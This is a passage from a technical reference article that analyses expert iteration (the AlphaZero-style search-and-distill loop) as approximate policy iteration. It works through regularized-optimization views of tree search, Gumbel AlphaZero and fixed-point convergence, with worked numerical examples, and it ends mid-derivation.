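# Expert Iteration as Approximate Policy Iteration: What a Search-and-Distill Loop Converges To and What It Maximizes

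## The search-and-distill loop and the question of its objective

Expert iteration is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. It combines a slow search with a fast neural network. The search looks ahead to find a good action, the network learns to choose the same action without looking ahead, and the network then guides the next search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on the board game Hex. DeepMind independently developed almost the same algorithm and used it for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules alone. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program in *AlphaGo Zero* on 18 October 2017. AlphaZero later applied the algorithm to chess and shogi.

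A search-and-distill loop has no explicit statement of what the finished network maximizes. The part of the training loss that shapes the network's choices measures how well it copies the search. The search favors positions that an evaluator scores highly, but the evaluator is often the same network, which also guides the search. So the objective, if there is one, has to follow from where the loop converges. Expert iteration approximates policy iteration, an older algorithm with a theorem establishing where it converges.

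### Policy iteration, done exactly

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, and a rule giving the probabilities of the next state and the reward for each state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … , where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The action value q_π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The state value v_π(s) is the expected return from following π from s onward. Board games can be described the same way, with a single reward at the end and a policy to learn for each player.

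Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based Search*, define the optimal value q⋆(s, a) as the highest value that any policy attains there, and an optimal policy as any policy whose value function is q⋆. Optimal state values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

v⋆(s) = max over actions a of the expected value of [ r + γ v⋆(s′) ]

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. In words, the best one can do from s is to take the action with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted best continuation.

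Policy iteration alternates between evaluation, which computes q_π for the current policy, and improvement, which builds a new policy that takes the action with the highest q_π in every state. Silver and Barreto count an operator as an improvement operator only if the new policy's values are at least as high as the old ones everywhere, and equal to them only if the old ones were already optimal. If the operator leaves a policy unchanged, its values are also unchanged, so they must be q⋆. Every fixed point therefore maximizes the true return, and with finitely many states and actions the algorithm reaches one in finitely many rounds.

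An invented example with two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9 shows the mechanics. Staying in A gives a reward of 1, staying in B gives 4, and moving between them gives 0. The initial policy stays in A and moves from B to A.

| Round | Policy | v(A) | v(B) | A: stay / move | B: stay / move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay in A, move out of B | 10 | 9 | 10 / 8.1 | 12.1 / 9 |
| 2 | stay in A, stay in B | 10 | 40 | 10 / 36 | 40 / 9 |
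| 3 | move out of A, stay in B | 36 | 40 | 33.4 / 36 | 40 / 32.4 |

The last two columns give the action values, and the next policy takes the action with the higher value in each state. In round 1, moving out of A looks worse (8.1 against 10), but only because the current policy would leave B immediately. Once round 2 has corrected the behaviour in B, moving is clearly better. In round 3 the greedy choice agrees with the policy in both states, so the algorithm stops.

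Looking further ahead would have saved a round, which is why the loop includes a search. With the round 1 values, moving from A and then staying in B gives 0 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 9 = 10.89, while staying in A twice gives 10. The h-step greedy policy, which takes the first action of the best h-step plan and scores the plan's final state with the value function, is already optimal here with h = 2.

### A tree search, and the loop around it

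Go has too many positions for a table of values, and too many continuations for a search to try every plan. Monte Carlo tree search explores selectively. It grows a tree of positions from the current one (the root) by running many simulations, and each action in the tree carries a visit count N, a mean value Q and a prior P, the probability that the network gives to that action. In the version that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe for AlphaGo Zero, one simulation runs like this:

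1. Select: starting at the root, keep taking the action with the highest Q + U, where U = c · P · √(sum of N over all actions in the position) / (1 + N) and c is a constant, until the path leaves the tree.
2. Expand: add the new position to the tree, with the network's priors on its actions.
3. Evaluate: score the new position with the network's value estimate.
4. Back up: raise N by one along the whole path, and update each Q to the mean of all scores found beneath it.

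The bonus U favours actions to which the network gives high probability and which the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as N grows, so the choice depends increasingly on Q. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and then read off the visit distribution, the share of simulations that each root action received. The Hex program ran 10,000 simulations and used a somewhat different bonus. It also scored new positions with a rollout, which quickly plays the game to the end, and later versions added a value network.

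Anthony and colleagues call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. In each round, the apprentice generates positions by self-play, and the expert searches from each position and records a target. A new apprentice trains on those targets and is then built into the search to form the next expert. Anthony and colleagues prefer to use the whole visit distribution as the target, with the loss −Σ_a [n(a)/n] log π(a), where n(a)/n is the share of visits to action a. The alternative is to copy only the move that the search finally chose. Networks trained on the two kinds of target had nearly equal errors in predicting that move (47.7% for the distribution, 47.0% for the single move), but the one trained on the distribution was about 50 Elo points stronger. (A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.) Anthony and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a visit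 distribution shows when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so the network loses little by confusing them.

AlphaGo Zero trains policy and value together. For a position with search distribution π_search and eventual game result z, which is +1 or −1 for the player to move, the loss is

(z − v)² − Σ_a π_search(a) log π_θ(a) + c′‖θ‖²

where v is the network's value estimate, π_θ its policy, θ its weights, and the last term a small penalty on large weights. The sum in the middle is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. One difference from the Hex program sounds like bookkeeping but is not. AlphaGo Zero takes z from games in which the search chose the moves, so v estimates how well the searching player does. Anthony and colleagues could not afford that many expert games and used games of the bare apprentice, so their v estimates how well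 the network does without search.

Both programs are approximate policy iteration, as both groups said, and use a network in place of a table. Silver and colleagues write that search improves the policy and self-play with search evaluates it, after which training "projects" both results back into the set of functions that the network can represent. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) write that the difference from the textbook algorithm is in the improvement step, which looks several moves ahead, while ordinary greedy improvement looks only one move ahead.

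The theorem requires exact values and an operator that improves every policy that is not yet optimal. A finite search guided by a fallible network guarantees neither, so the theorem does not fully hold after the substitution. The AlphaGo Zero paper claims only that the search probabilities "usually" pick much stronger moves than the raw network, and Silver and Barreto call AlphaZero's improvement operator heuristic. *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) criticized the earlier papers for offering no theory and analysed a variant that is provably near-optimal. *Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) presented a framework that covers both programs and showed that combining model-based search with imitation can give a larger improvement per step. These results concern the true return, for algorithms designed to make proofs possible. They do not establish what an ordinary loop,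 with its usual approximations, ends up maximizing.

### The Hex experiments

Anthony and colleagues tested whether the loop learns faster and plays better than the alternatives, using a 9×9 board for all their 2017 experiments. Tree search with a trained policy network won 97% of games against the same search without one. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search raised its win rate only to 56%. Adding the network improved play far more than extra search did, even accounting for the network halving the search's speed.

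The main comparison was with REINFORCE, a method that does no search and makes actions more probable when they led to wins. Both methods started from the same network, which had already learned to imitate a plain tree search, and neither used a value network. Over five runs each, expert iteration reached stronger policies sooner and improved at every iteration. Time here means the number of network evaluations, which excludes the rest of the search's computation. Keeping data from earlier rounds worked substantially better than using only new data in each round.

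In a longer run, they added a value network after about 550,000 positions and then generated about 7.4 million more expert moves. This version clearly beat one that continued for the same time with only a policy network. Later apprentices, playing without search, also comfortably beat experts from earlier in the same run. Copying alone is unlikely to produce that result, so the iteration contributed to the improvement.

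The final player won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. MoHex 1.0 was no longer the best Hex program by then, since MoHex 2.0 was roughly 250 Elo stronger on a larger board. In the 2019 paper, Anthony and colleagues beat MoHex 2.0 on the 9×9 board with an expert that uses no search tree. They also ran the same loop with three different searches, and stronger searches produced stronger networks. Tree search produced the strongest network, and plain Monte Carlo search, which amounts to ordinary approximate policy iteration, produced the weakest.

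These results are of limited use for identifying the loop's objective. The authors remark that the 2017 training curves did not appear to have converged, so the curves offer little evidence of where the loop would stop improving.

### A policy that search cannot improve

The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in a blog post of October 2017 titled *AlphaGo Zero*, put the stopping point at the centre. He treated the search as a function that takes the network's policy p and returns a better one, π(p), and said that the goal of learning is a policy p⋆ with

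π(p⋆) = p⋆

so that search has nothing left to add. (Paul Christiano read the program the same way in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*.) Huszár then looked at the difference π(p) − p as an arrow attached to each policy, pointing the way training should push it. If the arrows happened to be the slope of some function, following them would be ordinary hill-climbing on that function. He pointed out that there is no guarantee of this. Arrows can circulate, and when they lead round a loop back to the start, no single quantity can have gone up the whole way.

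He also noted that the search calls the network at many positions inside the tree, so its output at the root depends on all of the network's weights and not just on the policy at the root. AlphaGo Zero ignores this dependence in training. It treats the search's output as a fixed target, takes a step towards it, and searches again. Each step descends a valid loss, but the loss changes after every round.

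Search still improved play at the end of training for both AlphaGo Zero and a network from the 2019 Hex runs, so neither had reached the fixed point at which Huszár expected one could throw the search away. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's raw network had an Elo rating of 3,055 and the full program 5,185. Part of that 2,130-point gap is due to the longer thinking time in the tournament (5 seconds a move, against 0.4 in training), but the gap is so large that the network was clearly still much weaker than its own search. In Hex, the gap narrowed during training but did not close. With 800 simulations per move, the search that had trained the network beat it by 466 Elo early in training, by 198 about halfway through and by 166 at the end. The comparison is rough because each figure comes from a separate tournament with its own scale.

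### What would count as an objective

If a loop settles, the resulting policy is always optimal for some reward, so asking whether such a reward exists tells us nothing about the policy. For example, if the reward is 1 at every step, whatever the agent does, and γ = 0.9, every policy is worth exactly 10 in every state. Every policy is therefore optimal by Silver and Barreto's definition, including the one that keeps walking out of B. Requiring the policy to be the *only* optimum hardly helps, because a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else makes any deterministic policy the unique optimum.

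The fixed-point equation can be turned into an objective in a similar way, by taking the negative of the mismatch between a policy and the policy that search produces from it. If the network can copy the search exactly, this objective is highest at the fixed points and nowhere else. Every such loop therefore "maximizes agreement with its own search", but knowing this doesn't help predict how the agent will behave.

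An implicit objective is informative only if we can write it down before seeing the final policy, using the rewards, the evaluator, the search settings and any fixed reference policy. It must also score other policies by what they achieve, not just by how far they are from being fixed points. We can then test the objective by checking, for example, whether it correctly predicts which way the policy should move if the evaluator changes.

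The simplest candidate for the loop's objective is the evaluator's score. In the two-state example, a frozen evaluator might wrongly rate A at 50 and B at 40. One-step search would then score staying in A above moving (1 + 45 = 46, against 36) and leaving B above staying (45, against 40). The network learns these choices, the next search makes the same ones, and the loop settles on a policy that maximizes the score it was given but earns 10 from A when 36 was available.

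If the loop also retrains its evaluator on actual outcomes, the true return influences the result again. A's score then drops to 10 and B's to 9, as in round 1 of the table, and the loop improves from there until it reaches the optimum. Whether a real system behaves like the frozen version or the corrected one depends on what its evaluator learns from.

Another possibility is that the loop maximizes a regularized return, meaning the return, or the evaluator's score, minus a penalty for straying from some reference policy. *MCTS as regularized policy optimization* (2020) supports this possibility by recasting AlphaZero's search step as an optimization with a similar penalty. A policy that maximizes a regularized return can still give some probability to lower-rated actions.

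When each attempt either passes or fails, as when a checker accepts or rejects a proof, the loop may instead maximize a transformed success rate. If it maximizes the average logarithm of the success probability, for instance, going from 1% to 2% on a hard problem raises the objective as much as going from 50% to 100% on an easier one. A network with limited capacity will then divide that capacity among problems differently than it would under the untransformed success rate.

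There may also be no quantity that the loop maximizes. Huszár's circulating arrows are a reason to suspect this for some loops, but they don't prove it. Policy iteration doesn't follow the slope of the return either (it switches, in each state, to whichever action currently looks best), yet it stops only where the return is highest. Stronger evidence would be a loop that cycles forever, or one that stops at different policies depending on where it started, with no quantity built from the loop's ingredients that all those policies maximize.

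## Writing the search step as an optimization problem

AlphaZero's search selects the action with the highest Q + U, a rule its designers crafted by hand. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) showed that this rule approximately finds the action probabilities that maximize average value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. So a single search has an explicit objective, provided we treat the values it has computed as fixed.

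### From the selection rule to an objective

Take one position with |A| available actions. Write q(a) for the search's value estimate of action a, π_θ(a) for its prior, n(a) for its visits so far, and N for the visits to all actions together. In this notation, the rule selects the action with the highest

q(a) + c · π_θ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Grill and colleagues define the visit distribution with one extra visit per action, to avoid dividing by zero, and collect the remaining factors into a regularization weight:

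π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N)

λ_N = c · √N / (|A| + N)

Since 1 + n(a) equals (|A| + N) · π̂(a), the selection score becomes

q(a) + λ_N · π_θ(a) / π̂(a)

Now consider a function that grades any policy y at this position:

J(y) = Σ_a q(a) y(a) − λ_N · KL(π_θ, y)

The sum is the average value of an action drawn from y. KL(π_θ, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_a π_θ(a) log[π_θ(a)/y(a)]. It is zero when y equals the prior, and it grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for any action with nonzero prior probability. The derivative of J with respect to y(a) is q(a) + λ_N π_θ(a)/y(a). At y = π̂ this derivative equals the selection score, so AlphaZero visits the action for which a small increase in probability raises J the most.

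One more visit to action a moves π̂ a fraction 1/(|A| + N + 1) of the way towards the policy that always plays a. To first order, J changes by that fraction of the difference between a's score and the average score under π̂. The average is the same for every action, so the highest-scoring action gives the largest gain. This step has the form of the Frank–Wolfe method from convex optimization. The match with gradient ascent is only approximate, because each visit is a step of fixed size that can overshoot and also changes q and λ_N.

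### The exact solution

At the maximum of J, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so every action must have the same score. Calling that common score α and solving for the policy gives

π̄(a) = λ_N · π_θ(a) / (α − q(a))

α is the number above every q(a) that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It lies between the largest q(a) + λ_N π_θ(a) and the largest q(a) plus λ_N. The sum of the probabilities decreases as α increases over this range, so bisection can find α. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, use Newton's method instead. They also point out that the selection scores of different actions get closer as an ordinary search proceeds, and that π̄ is the policy that makes them equal immediately.

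Multiplying the equal-score condition by π̄(a) and summing over actions shows that α equals λ_N plus the average value under π̄. An action therefore gains probability relative to its prior exactly when its value exceeds the new policy's average.

π̄ also never has a lower average q than the prior, because the prior is a candidate policy with zero penalty and π̄ must score at least as well. This holds even when the values q are wrong, so it guarantees improvement only by the search's own estimates, not in the true return.

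With two actions and c = 1.25, the weight λ_N is about 0.40 after 5 simulations, 0.17 after 50 and 0.044 after 800 (1.25 × 28.28 / 802). For large N it shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, use 1.25 as the base value of c and let it grow slowly with the visits, which would raise the value at 800 simulations to about 0.045.

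Suppose the prior gives one action 90% and the other 10%, and their estimated values stay at 0.5 and 0.6 during the search. Then π̄ gives the better action 13% after 5 simulations, 19% after 50 and 63% after 800. The simulation budget changes the target even when the value estimates stay the same.

The weight is in the same units as q, so its effect depends on how the program scales values. In the implementation that Grill and colleagues describe, the search subtracts the lowest value in the tree and divides by the range. A weight of 0.044 then means 4.4% of the range of values found in that search, so the penalty, measured in reward, differs between positions.

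### How closely the visits track the solution

The equal-score condition lets us replace q(a) in AlphaZero's selection score, which then reads

α + λ_N · π_θ(a) · [1/π̂(a) − 1/π̄(a)]

Both distributions sum to 1, so at least one action has a visit share no greater than its probability under π̄, and for that action the bracket is zero or positive. The selected action has the highest score, so its bracket is also zero or positive. AlphaZero therefore always visits an action whose visit share is at or below its probability under π̄.

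If π̄ stayed constant during the search, this rule would keep the visits close to it. No action could overshoot by more than one visit's worth, 1/(|A| + N), and an action could fall short only by as much as all the others overshoot together. This gives the bound that Grill and colleagues prove, for every action:

|π̂(a) − π̄(a)| ≤ (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N)

For two actions and 800 simulations, the bound is 0.12 percentage points. It is much looser with many actions. Go on the full board has 362 actions (every point, plus passing), and at AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations the bound allows an error of 18 points on a single move. With 18 actions and 5 simulations, it allows 74 points, so it barely constrains the error.

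In a real search π̄ does not stay constant. The steady fall of λ_N disturbs it only mildly, but q can jump when the search finds a strong reply, and the visits then need many simulations to catch up. So the bound applies to a search whose values have settled. The extra visit per action in π̂ also matters when there are few simulations. With 18 actions and 5 simulations, these extra visits make up 18 of the 23 that π̂ counts. AlphaGo Zero leaves them out and trains on n(a)/N.

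### Other penalties

Changing the bonus changes the corresponding penalty. Grill and colleagues work this out for a family of penalties, including the KL divergence in the opposite direction and the penalty implied by UCT, an older tree-search rule. Standard UCT has no prior, so they add one. With a uniform prior, their version reduces to the original. The UCT solution in the table follows from the same equal-score condition.

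| Penalty | Bonus in the selection rule | Policy that maximizes the objective |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π_θ, y), AlphaZero | c · π_θ · √N / (1 + n) | λ π_θ / (α − q) |
| KL(y, π_θ) | (c/√N) · log[π_θ / (1 + n)] | proportional to π_θ exp(q/λ) |
| 2 − 2 Σ √(y π_θ), UCT | c · √(π_θ log N / (1 + n)) | λ² π_θ / (α − q)² |

*Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Schramm and Boularias, 2024) identifies the UCT penalty as the Hellinger divergence. The penalty's weight, c√(log N / (|A| + N)), also falls roughly as 1/√N.

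The two KL directions can give quite different policies. Keeping the invented prior of 90% and 10% and a weight of 0.044, the better action receives these probabilities:

| Lead in value of the low-prior action | With KL(π_θ, y) | With KL(y, π_θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 99.99% |

AlphaZero's penalty responds sooner to a small lead, but it keeps more probability on a clearly worse action. When an action trails by a wide margin d, its share under AlphaZero's penalty is about λπ_θ/d, so its visits still grow like √N. Under UCT's penalty, the share is about λ²π_θ/d², and the visits grow only like log N. Under KL(y, π_θ), the share falls exponentially in d/λ. Frankston and Howard find the exponential formula appealing and easy to compute but suspect that it penalizes the least-favored actions too much. They had not tested it.

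A penalty can also apply to which states the search covers, rather than to the choice at each position. Schramm and Boularias penalize uneven coverage of the state space and derive a probability of expanding each tree node, λ · Vol/(α − V), which has AlphaZero's form. V is the return of the path through the node, and Vol is the volume of the region the node represents. Their search outperformed AlphaZero on several robot navigation problems, where the difficulty is reaching distant places.

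### Values that depend on the network

In J, q is a list of fixed numbers, but, as Huszár noted, the search's output also depends on the network at positions deeper in the tree. An example from Frankston and Howard shows how much the choices there can matter. Going left at the root ends the game with a score of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between scores of −3 and 2. If the second choice follows a uniform prior, going right is worth −0.5 on average, and the formula for π̄ at the root favors left. If the search first applies the formula to the second choice, going right is worth about 1.98, and π̄ at the root gives right a probability of 98.4% (with about 1,000 simulations and c = 1).

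Deeper positions also have fewer simulations, so their penalties are stronger. With two actions and c = 1.25, λ_N is 0.25 at a position with 20 visits, compared with 0.044 at a root with 800. Grill and colleagues note that the root values therefore slightly underestimate the value of the policy the program would follow if it ran a new search at every move.

J describes what one search does with the current values. Finding the effect of repeating the step takes a separate calculation, which is simplest when q stays constant.

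### Experiments with the exact solution

A search already computes q, so a program can calculate π̄ directly instead of waiting for visits to approximate it. Grill and colleagues expected this to help most when simulations are few. A newly found good line affects π̄ immediately but changes the visit counts only gradually. With five visits, the counts can represent probabilities only in steps of 20%. An action with a low prior may get no visits, and training on visit counts then cannot raise its probability.

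They tried π̄ in three roles: as the target the network learns, as the rule for choosing actions inside the tree, and as the policy for acting in the game. Their baseline was a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of the game instead of using its rules. They tuned the baseline's settings on the Atari game Ms Pacman and reused them in all the experiments, so the tuning should not have favored π̄.

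Ms Pacman has at most 18 actions. With 50 simulations per step, averaged over eight training runs, the version using π̄ in all three roles was only marginally better than the baseline. With 5 simulations both did worse, but the π̄ version learned faster and ended significantly higher. With about 24 or more simulations, the two performed comparably.

In Cheetah Run, a simulated robot learns to run from camera images, with effectively 30 actions (five settings for each of six dimensions of movement). Over three runs at each of 4, 12 and 50 simulations, the π̄ version again did better at low budgets, and at 50 it reached the same final performance sooner. The final scores on four control tasks favor the π̄ version less consistently than the learning curves do. It scored 644 against 533 on Walker Run and 941 against 925 on Walker Walk, but 882 against 887 on Cheetah Run and 951 against 959 on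 Walker Stand. With three runs per task, only the Walker Run difference looks large enough to take seriously.

In separate tests of the three roles on Ms Pacman, most of the gain with 5 simulations came from learning π̄. With 50, neither learning π̄ nor acting on it made a noticeable difference, as expected if the root visits were by then close to π̄. Choosing actions with π̄ inside the tree still helped, probably because deeper positions have few visits even when the root has many. The tests measured game scores rather than the distance between π̂ and π̄, so they support the tracking argument only indirectly.

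### Optimized policies throughout the tree

Frankston and Howard build the whole search around π̄, which they call an optimized posterior policy. Their program first divides the simulations among the actions in proportion to the prior, at the root and at every position below it. It then works up from the leaves, computing π̄ at each position and using the resulting average value as the q of the move that leads there.

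Because the shape of the tree no longer depends on values found during the search, the network can evaluate all positions at the same depth together. For a single Othello position with 1,024 simulations, this cut the search time from 390 to 8.9 milliseconds. When both methods search many positions at once, as in training, the speedup is closer to threefold.

However, the new search cannot redirect effort towards promising moves. In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations each, it lost to AlphaZero's search by an average of 4.0 discs. With 512 simulations to AlphaZero's 256, it won by 7.2 discs and was still much faster. Frankston and Howard report that networks trained with the new search match AlphaZero-style networks in about a third of the training time.

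The program applies the formula for π̄ only to the actions it has searched, which affects which policies such a loop can learn. An action that receives no simulations gets probability zero in the training target, whatever its prior, even though the formula itself gives positive probability to every action with a positive prior. The allocation of simulations is partly random, so an action with a low prior is sometimes searched, but every search that misses it leaves it out of the target.

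### Gumbel AlphaZero and unvisited actions

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem of unvisited actions. Suppose three actions have values 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from the network earns 0.2 on average. A search that examines only the two most probable actions and plays the better one earns 0, so it makes the policy worse even though every value it computed was correct.

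Their remedy is to choose at random which actions to search. Gumbel AlphaZero adds a random number g(a), drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each action's prior. Taking the action with the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the prior, and taking the m highest is equivalent to sampling m actions without replacement. After searching these m actions, the program plays the one with the highest g(a) + log π_θ(a) + σ(q(a)), where g(a) is the same random number used to select the actions and σ is any increasing function.

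To prove the guarantee, let b be the action with the highest total before the search adds values, and let a be the action that the program finally plays. Since a's total was no higher than b's before the values were added and is no lower afterwards, σ(q(a)) must be at least σ(q(b)), and hence q(a) ≥ q(b). Because b is a fair sample from the prior, the program does at least as well as the network on average. In the three-action example with m = 2, a steep σ gives an average of about 0.49 instead of 0.2.

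To spend its simulations, the program uses a scheme called Sequential Halving. It splits the budget into phases, visits all remaining actions equally often within a phase, and then discards the worse half. As *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of these programs on Go, Othello and Atari games, explains, the sampled actions are too few for visit counts to serve as the training target. The target uses the values instead:

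π′(a) is proportional to π_θ(a) · exp(σ(q̃(a)))

Here q̃(a) is the search value if the program visited a, and otherwise v, the network policy's average value. This target is the KL(y, π_θ) solution from above. Danihelka and colleagues set σ(q) = (50 + largest visit count) · q, which corresponds to a weight λ of 1/(50 + largest visit count). After 5 simulations λ is at most 0.02, while AlphaZero's formula gives 0.40 for two actions. If both programs scale values the same way, Gumbel AlphaZero's target is much further from the prior at small simulation budgets.

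Filling in v for the unvisited actions preserves the guarantee. Subtracting v from the true average value of π′ leaves

(1/Z) · Σ over visited a of π_θ(a) · [exp(σ(q(a))) − exp(σ(v))] · [q(a) − v]

where Z is the constant that makes π′ sum to 1. Since σ is increasing, the two brackets in each term never have opposite signs, so the total cannot be negative. The unvisited actions drop out because v is an average over all actions, so whatever the visited ones lack, the unvisited ones must make up.

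In the three-action example, after one visit each to the first two actions, π′ puts more than 99.9% of the probability on the action that the program never tried. That inference is sound because if the average is 0.2 and the first two actions are worth 0, the third must be worth 1. Both guarantees assume correct values, but in practice v comes from a value network, and a small error in v could move just as much probability.

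On 9×9 Go, Danihelka and colleagues trained players with budgets of 2 to 200 simulations and tested them all with 800. They also included MuZero variants that used the exact solution for each KL direction. The Gumbel programs matched the state of the art across Go, chess and Atari, and with few simulations they significantly improved on earlier results. Danihelka and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero already works well with many simulations.

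All these formulas give an estimate from one noisy visit the same weight as one from a hundred. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying each action's advantage (its value minus the current policy's average) by τ²/(τ² + s²(a)) before applying the exponential formula. Here s²(a) is the variance of the error in the estimate and τ² reflects how widely true advantages vary, so noisier estimates shrink more. If the uncertainty is the same for every action, this is the same kind of step as Gumbel AlphaZero's, with a different λ. The change improved aggregate performance in experiments that included Gumbel AlphaZero on 9×9 Go and chess. The derivation assumes that errors average out to zero, so the method does not correct for an evaluator that consistently overrates some kind of position.

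### Searching a sample of the actions

Some tasks, such as setting dozens of robot joints to any angle, have too many actions to list. Hubert and colleagues handle this by drawing K actions from a proposal distribution β at each tree position and searching only among those. Keeping π_θ in the selection rule would be a mistake because, if β is the network's own policy, a likely action would benefit twice, first by being sampled more often and then by receiving a larger bonus.

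They correct this by multiplying the prior by β̂(a)/β(a), where β̂(a) is the share of the K draws that landed on a. This works because, apart from α, the formula for π̄ makes an action's probability proportional to its prior, so correcting the prior corrects the search output by the same factor. When β equals π_θ, the corrected prior is β̂, which is nearly uniform over the sampled actions. As K grows, the output converges to that of a search over all actions, with variance shrinking as 1/K. For small K, each search optimizes relative to a random approximation of the prior.

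In Go, where a full search considers 362 actions, searching over 50 sampled actions came close to the full search's playing strength. In Ms Pacman, sampling 2 of the 18 actions was too few for efficient learning, but sampling 3 nearly matched the full search. Each setting in these two games had only one training run. On a humanoid running task with 21 action dimensions and six runs per setting, 3 samples produced a good policy, and using more than 10 brought no visible benefit. Hubert and colleagues also compared the corrected and uncorrected priors on the humanoid. The correction helped most with 5 samples and no advance evaluation of the sampled actions, the condition in which the search depends most on its prior.

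## Solving for the fixed point with action values held constant

Suppose that every round of the loop assigns the same values q(a) to the actions at one position, that the search returns the exact solution π̄, and that the network copies it perfectly. Each round then replaces the policy π with

π̄(a) = λ π(a) / (α − q(a))

At a fixed point, π̄ = π. For any action with positive probability we can divide both sides by π(a), which leaves

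q(a) = α − λ

The right-hand side is the same for every action, so at a fixed point all the actions still in use have equal value.

Action values are exactly constant in a one-step search with a frozen evaluator, because each q(a) is then a reward plus a discounted score that never changes. Each state in the earlier two-state example with a frozen evaluator is therefore a separate problem of the kind solved here.

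Every deterministic policy meets the equal-value condition, since it uses only one action. A policy that always plays the worst move is therefore a fixed point, if actions with zero probability stay at zero. AlphaZero's step therefore fails Silver and Barreto's test for an improvement operator at any deterministic policy that isn't optimal. Textbook policy iteration can't get stuck this way, because it compares all actions, including those the current policy never takes.

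A loop that starts with some probability on every action avoids these traps. Take the best action, with value q⋆, and an action b whose value is lower by d. One round multiplies the ratio of their probabilities, best to b, by

(α − q(b)) / (α − q⋆) = 1 + d / (α − q⋆)

Since α is at most q⋆ + λ, the multiplier is at least 1 + d/λ. The ratio therefore grows at least geometrically, so b's probability goes to zero. The same holds for every other inferior action, so the loop converges to the best one. The argument still works if λ varies between rounds, as long as λ stays below a fixed bound.

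With constant action values, the loop maximizes the evaluator's score Σ q(a)π(a) without a penalty. The penalty in each search is proximal, meaning it discourages moving away from the current policy, which changes every round. It slows convergence but vanishes once the policy and its training target coincide. In *Geometric Value Iteration*, Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021) use the fact that the KL term vanishes at convergence to conclude that the limiting policy of a related algorithm is deterministic, which requires the best action to be unique.

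### Two actions, round by round

The derivation below and the numerical examples in the rest of the section are the reference's own calculations, not published results.

Let p be the current probability of the better of two actions, p′ its probability after one more round, and d its lead in value. The exact solution gives both actions the same selection score, so

d + λ p/p′ = λ (1 − p)/(1 − p′)

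When the lead d equals λ, dividing by λ gives 1 + p/p′ = (1 − p)/(1 − p′). This simplifies to p′² = p, so each round replaces p with √p. The table compares this update with the exponential one, which comes from the opposite KL direction.

| Round | AlphaZero's penalty | Exponential update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
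| 5 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Under AlphaZero's penalty, the better action's share passes 99% in round 8. Near the end, each round roughly halves the worse action's share. The penalty falls from 0.13λ in the first round to 0.05λ in the fourth, and keeps falling towards zero.

For any other lead, the same condition rearranges to

p = p′ · [1 − (d/λ)(1 − p′)]

which is a quadratic equation for p′. With a lead of 0.1, a starting probability of 10% and the weight of 0.044 that belongs to 800 simulations, the better action goes to 63%, 88%, 96%, 98.8% and 99.6%. With 5 simulations the weight is 0.40, and passing 99% takes 29 rounds. If the values really are constant, the simulation budget changes how fast the loop converges but not where it ends.

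The two updates differ most when the better action starts out very unlikely. Suppose its initial probability is one in a million and its lead in value equals λ. Its probability passes 50% in round 5 under the square-root rule, but only in round 14 under the exponential update, which multiplies its odds by e (about 2.7) each round.

Other improvement steps can be much slower. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, analyse one that multiplies the probability of each trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions) by its return, which must be positive, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. They prove that the expected return grows by the factor

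1 + (variance of the return) / (mean return)²

Suppose one action returns 1 and another returns 2. If the policy initially chooses each action half the time, one round of this update raises the expected return by 11%. If it initially chooses the better action only 0.1% of the time, the gain is only 0.1%. The update stops improving the policy when all trajectories with nonzero probability have the same return, which is the equal-value condition again. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that near-deterministic policies are dangerous because they stall learning, even when they don't perform badly.

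### Averaging over rounds

The exponential update has a simpler history than AlphaZero's. One round multiplies each probability by exp(q(a)/λ) and rescales, so after k rounds

π_k(a) is proportional to π_0(a) · exp(k q(a)/λ)

where π_0 is the initial policy. A single step from π_0 with weight λ/k gives exactly the same policy. If the loop stops after k rounds, its policy therefore maximizes

Σ_a q(a) y(a) − (λ/k) · KL(y, π_0)

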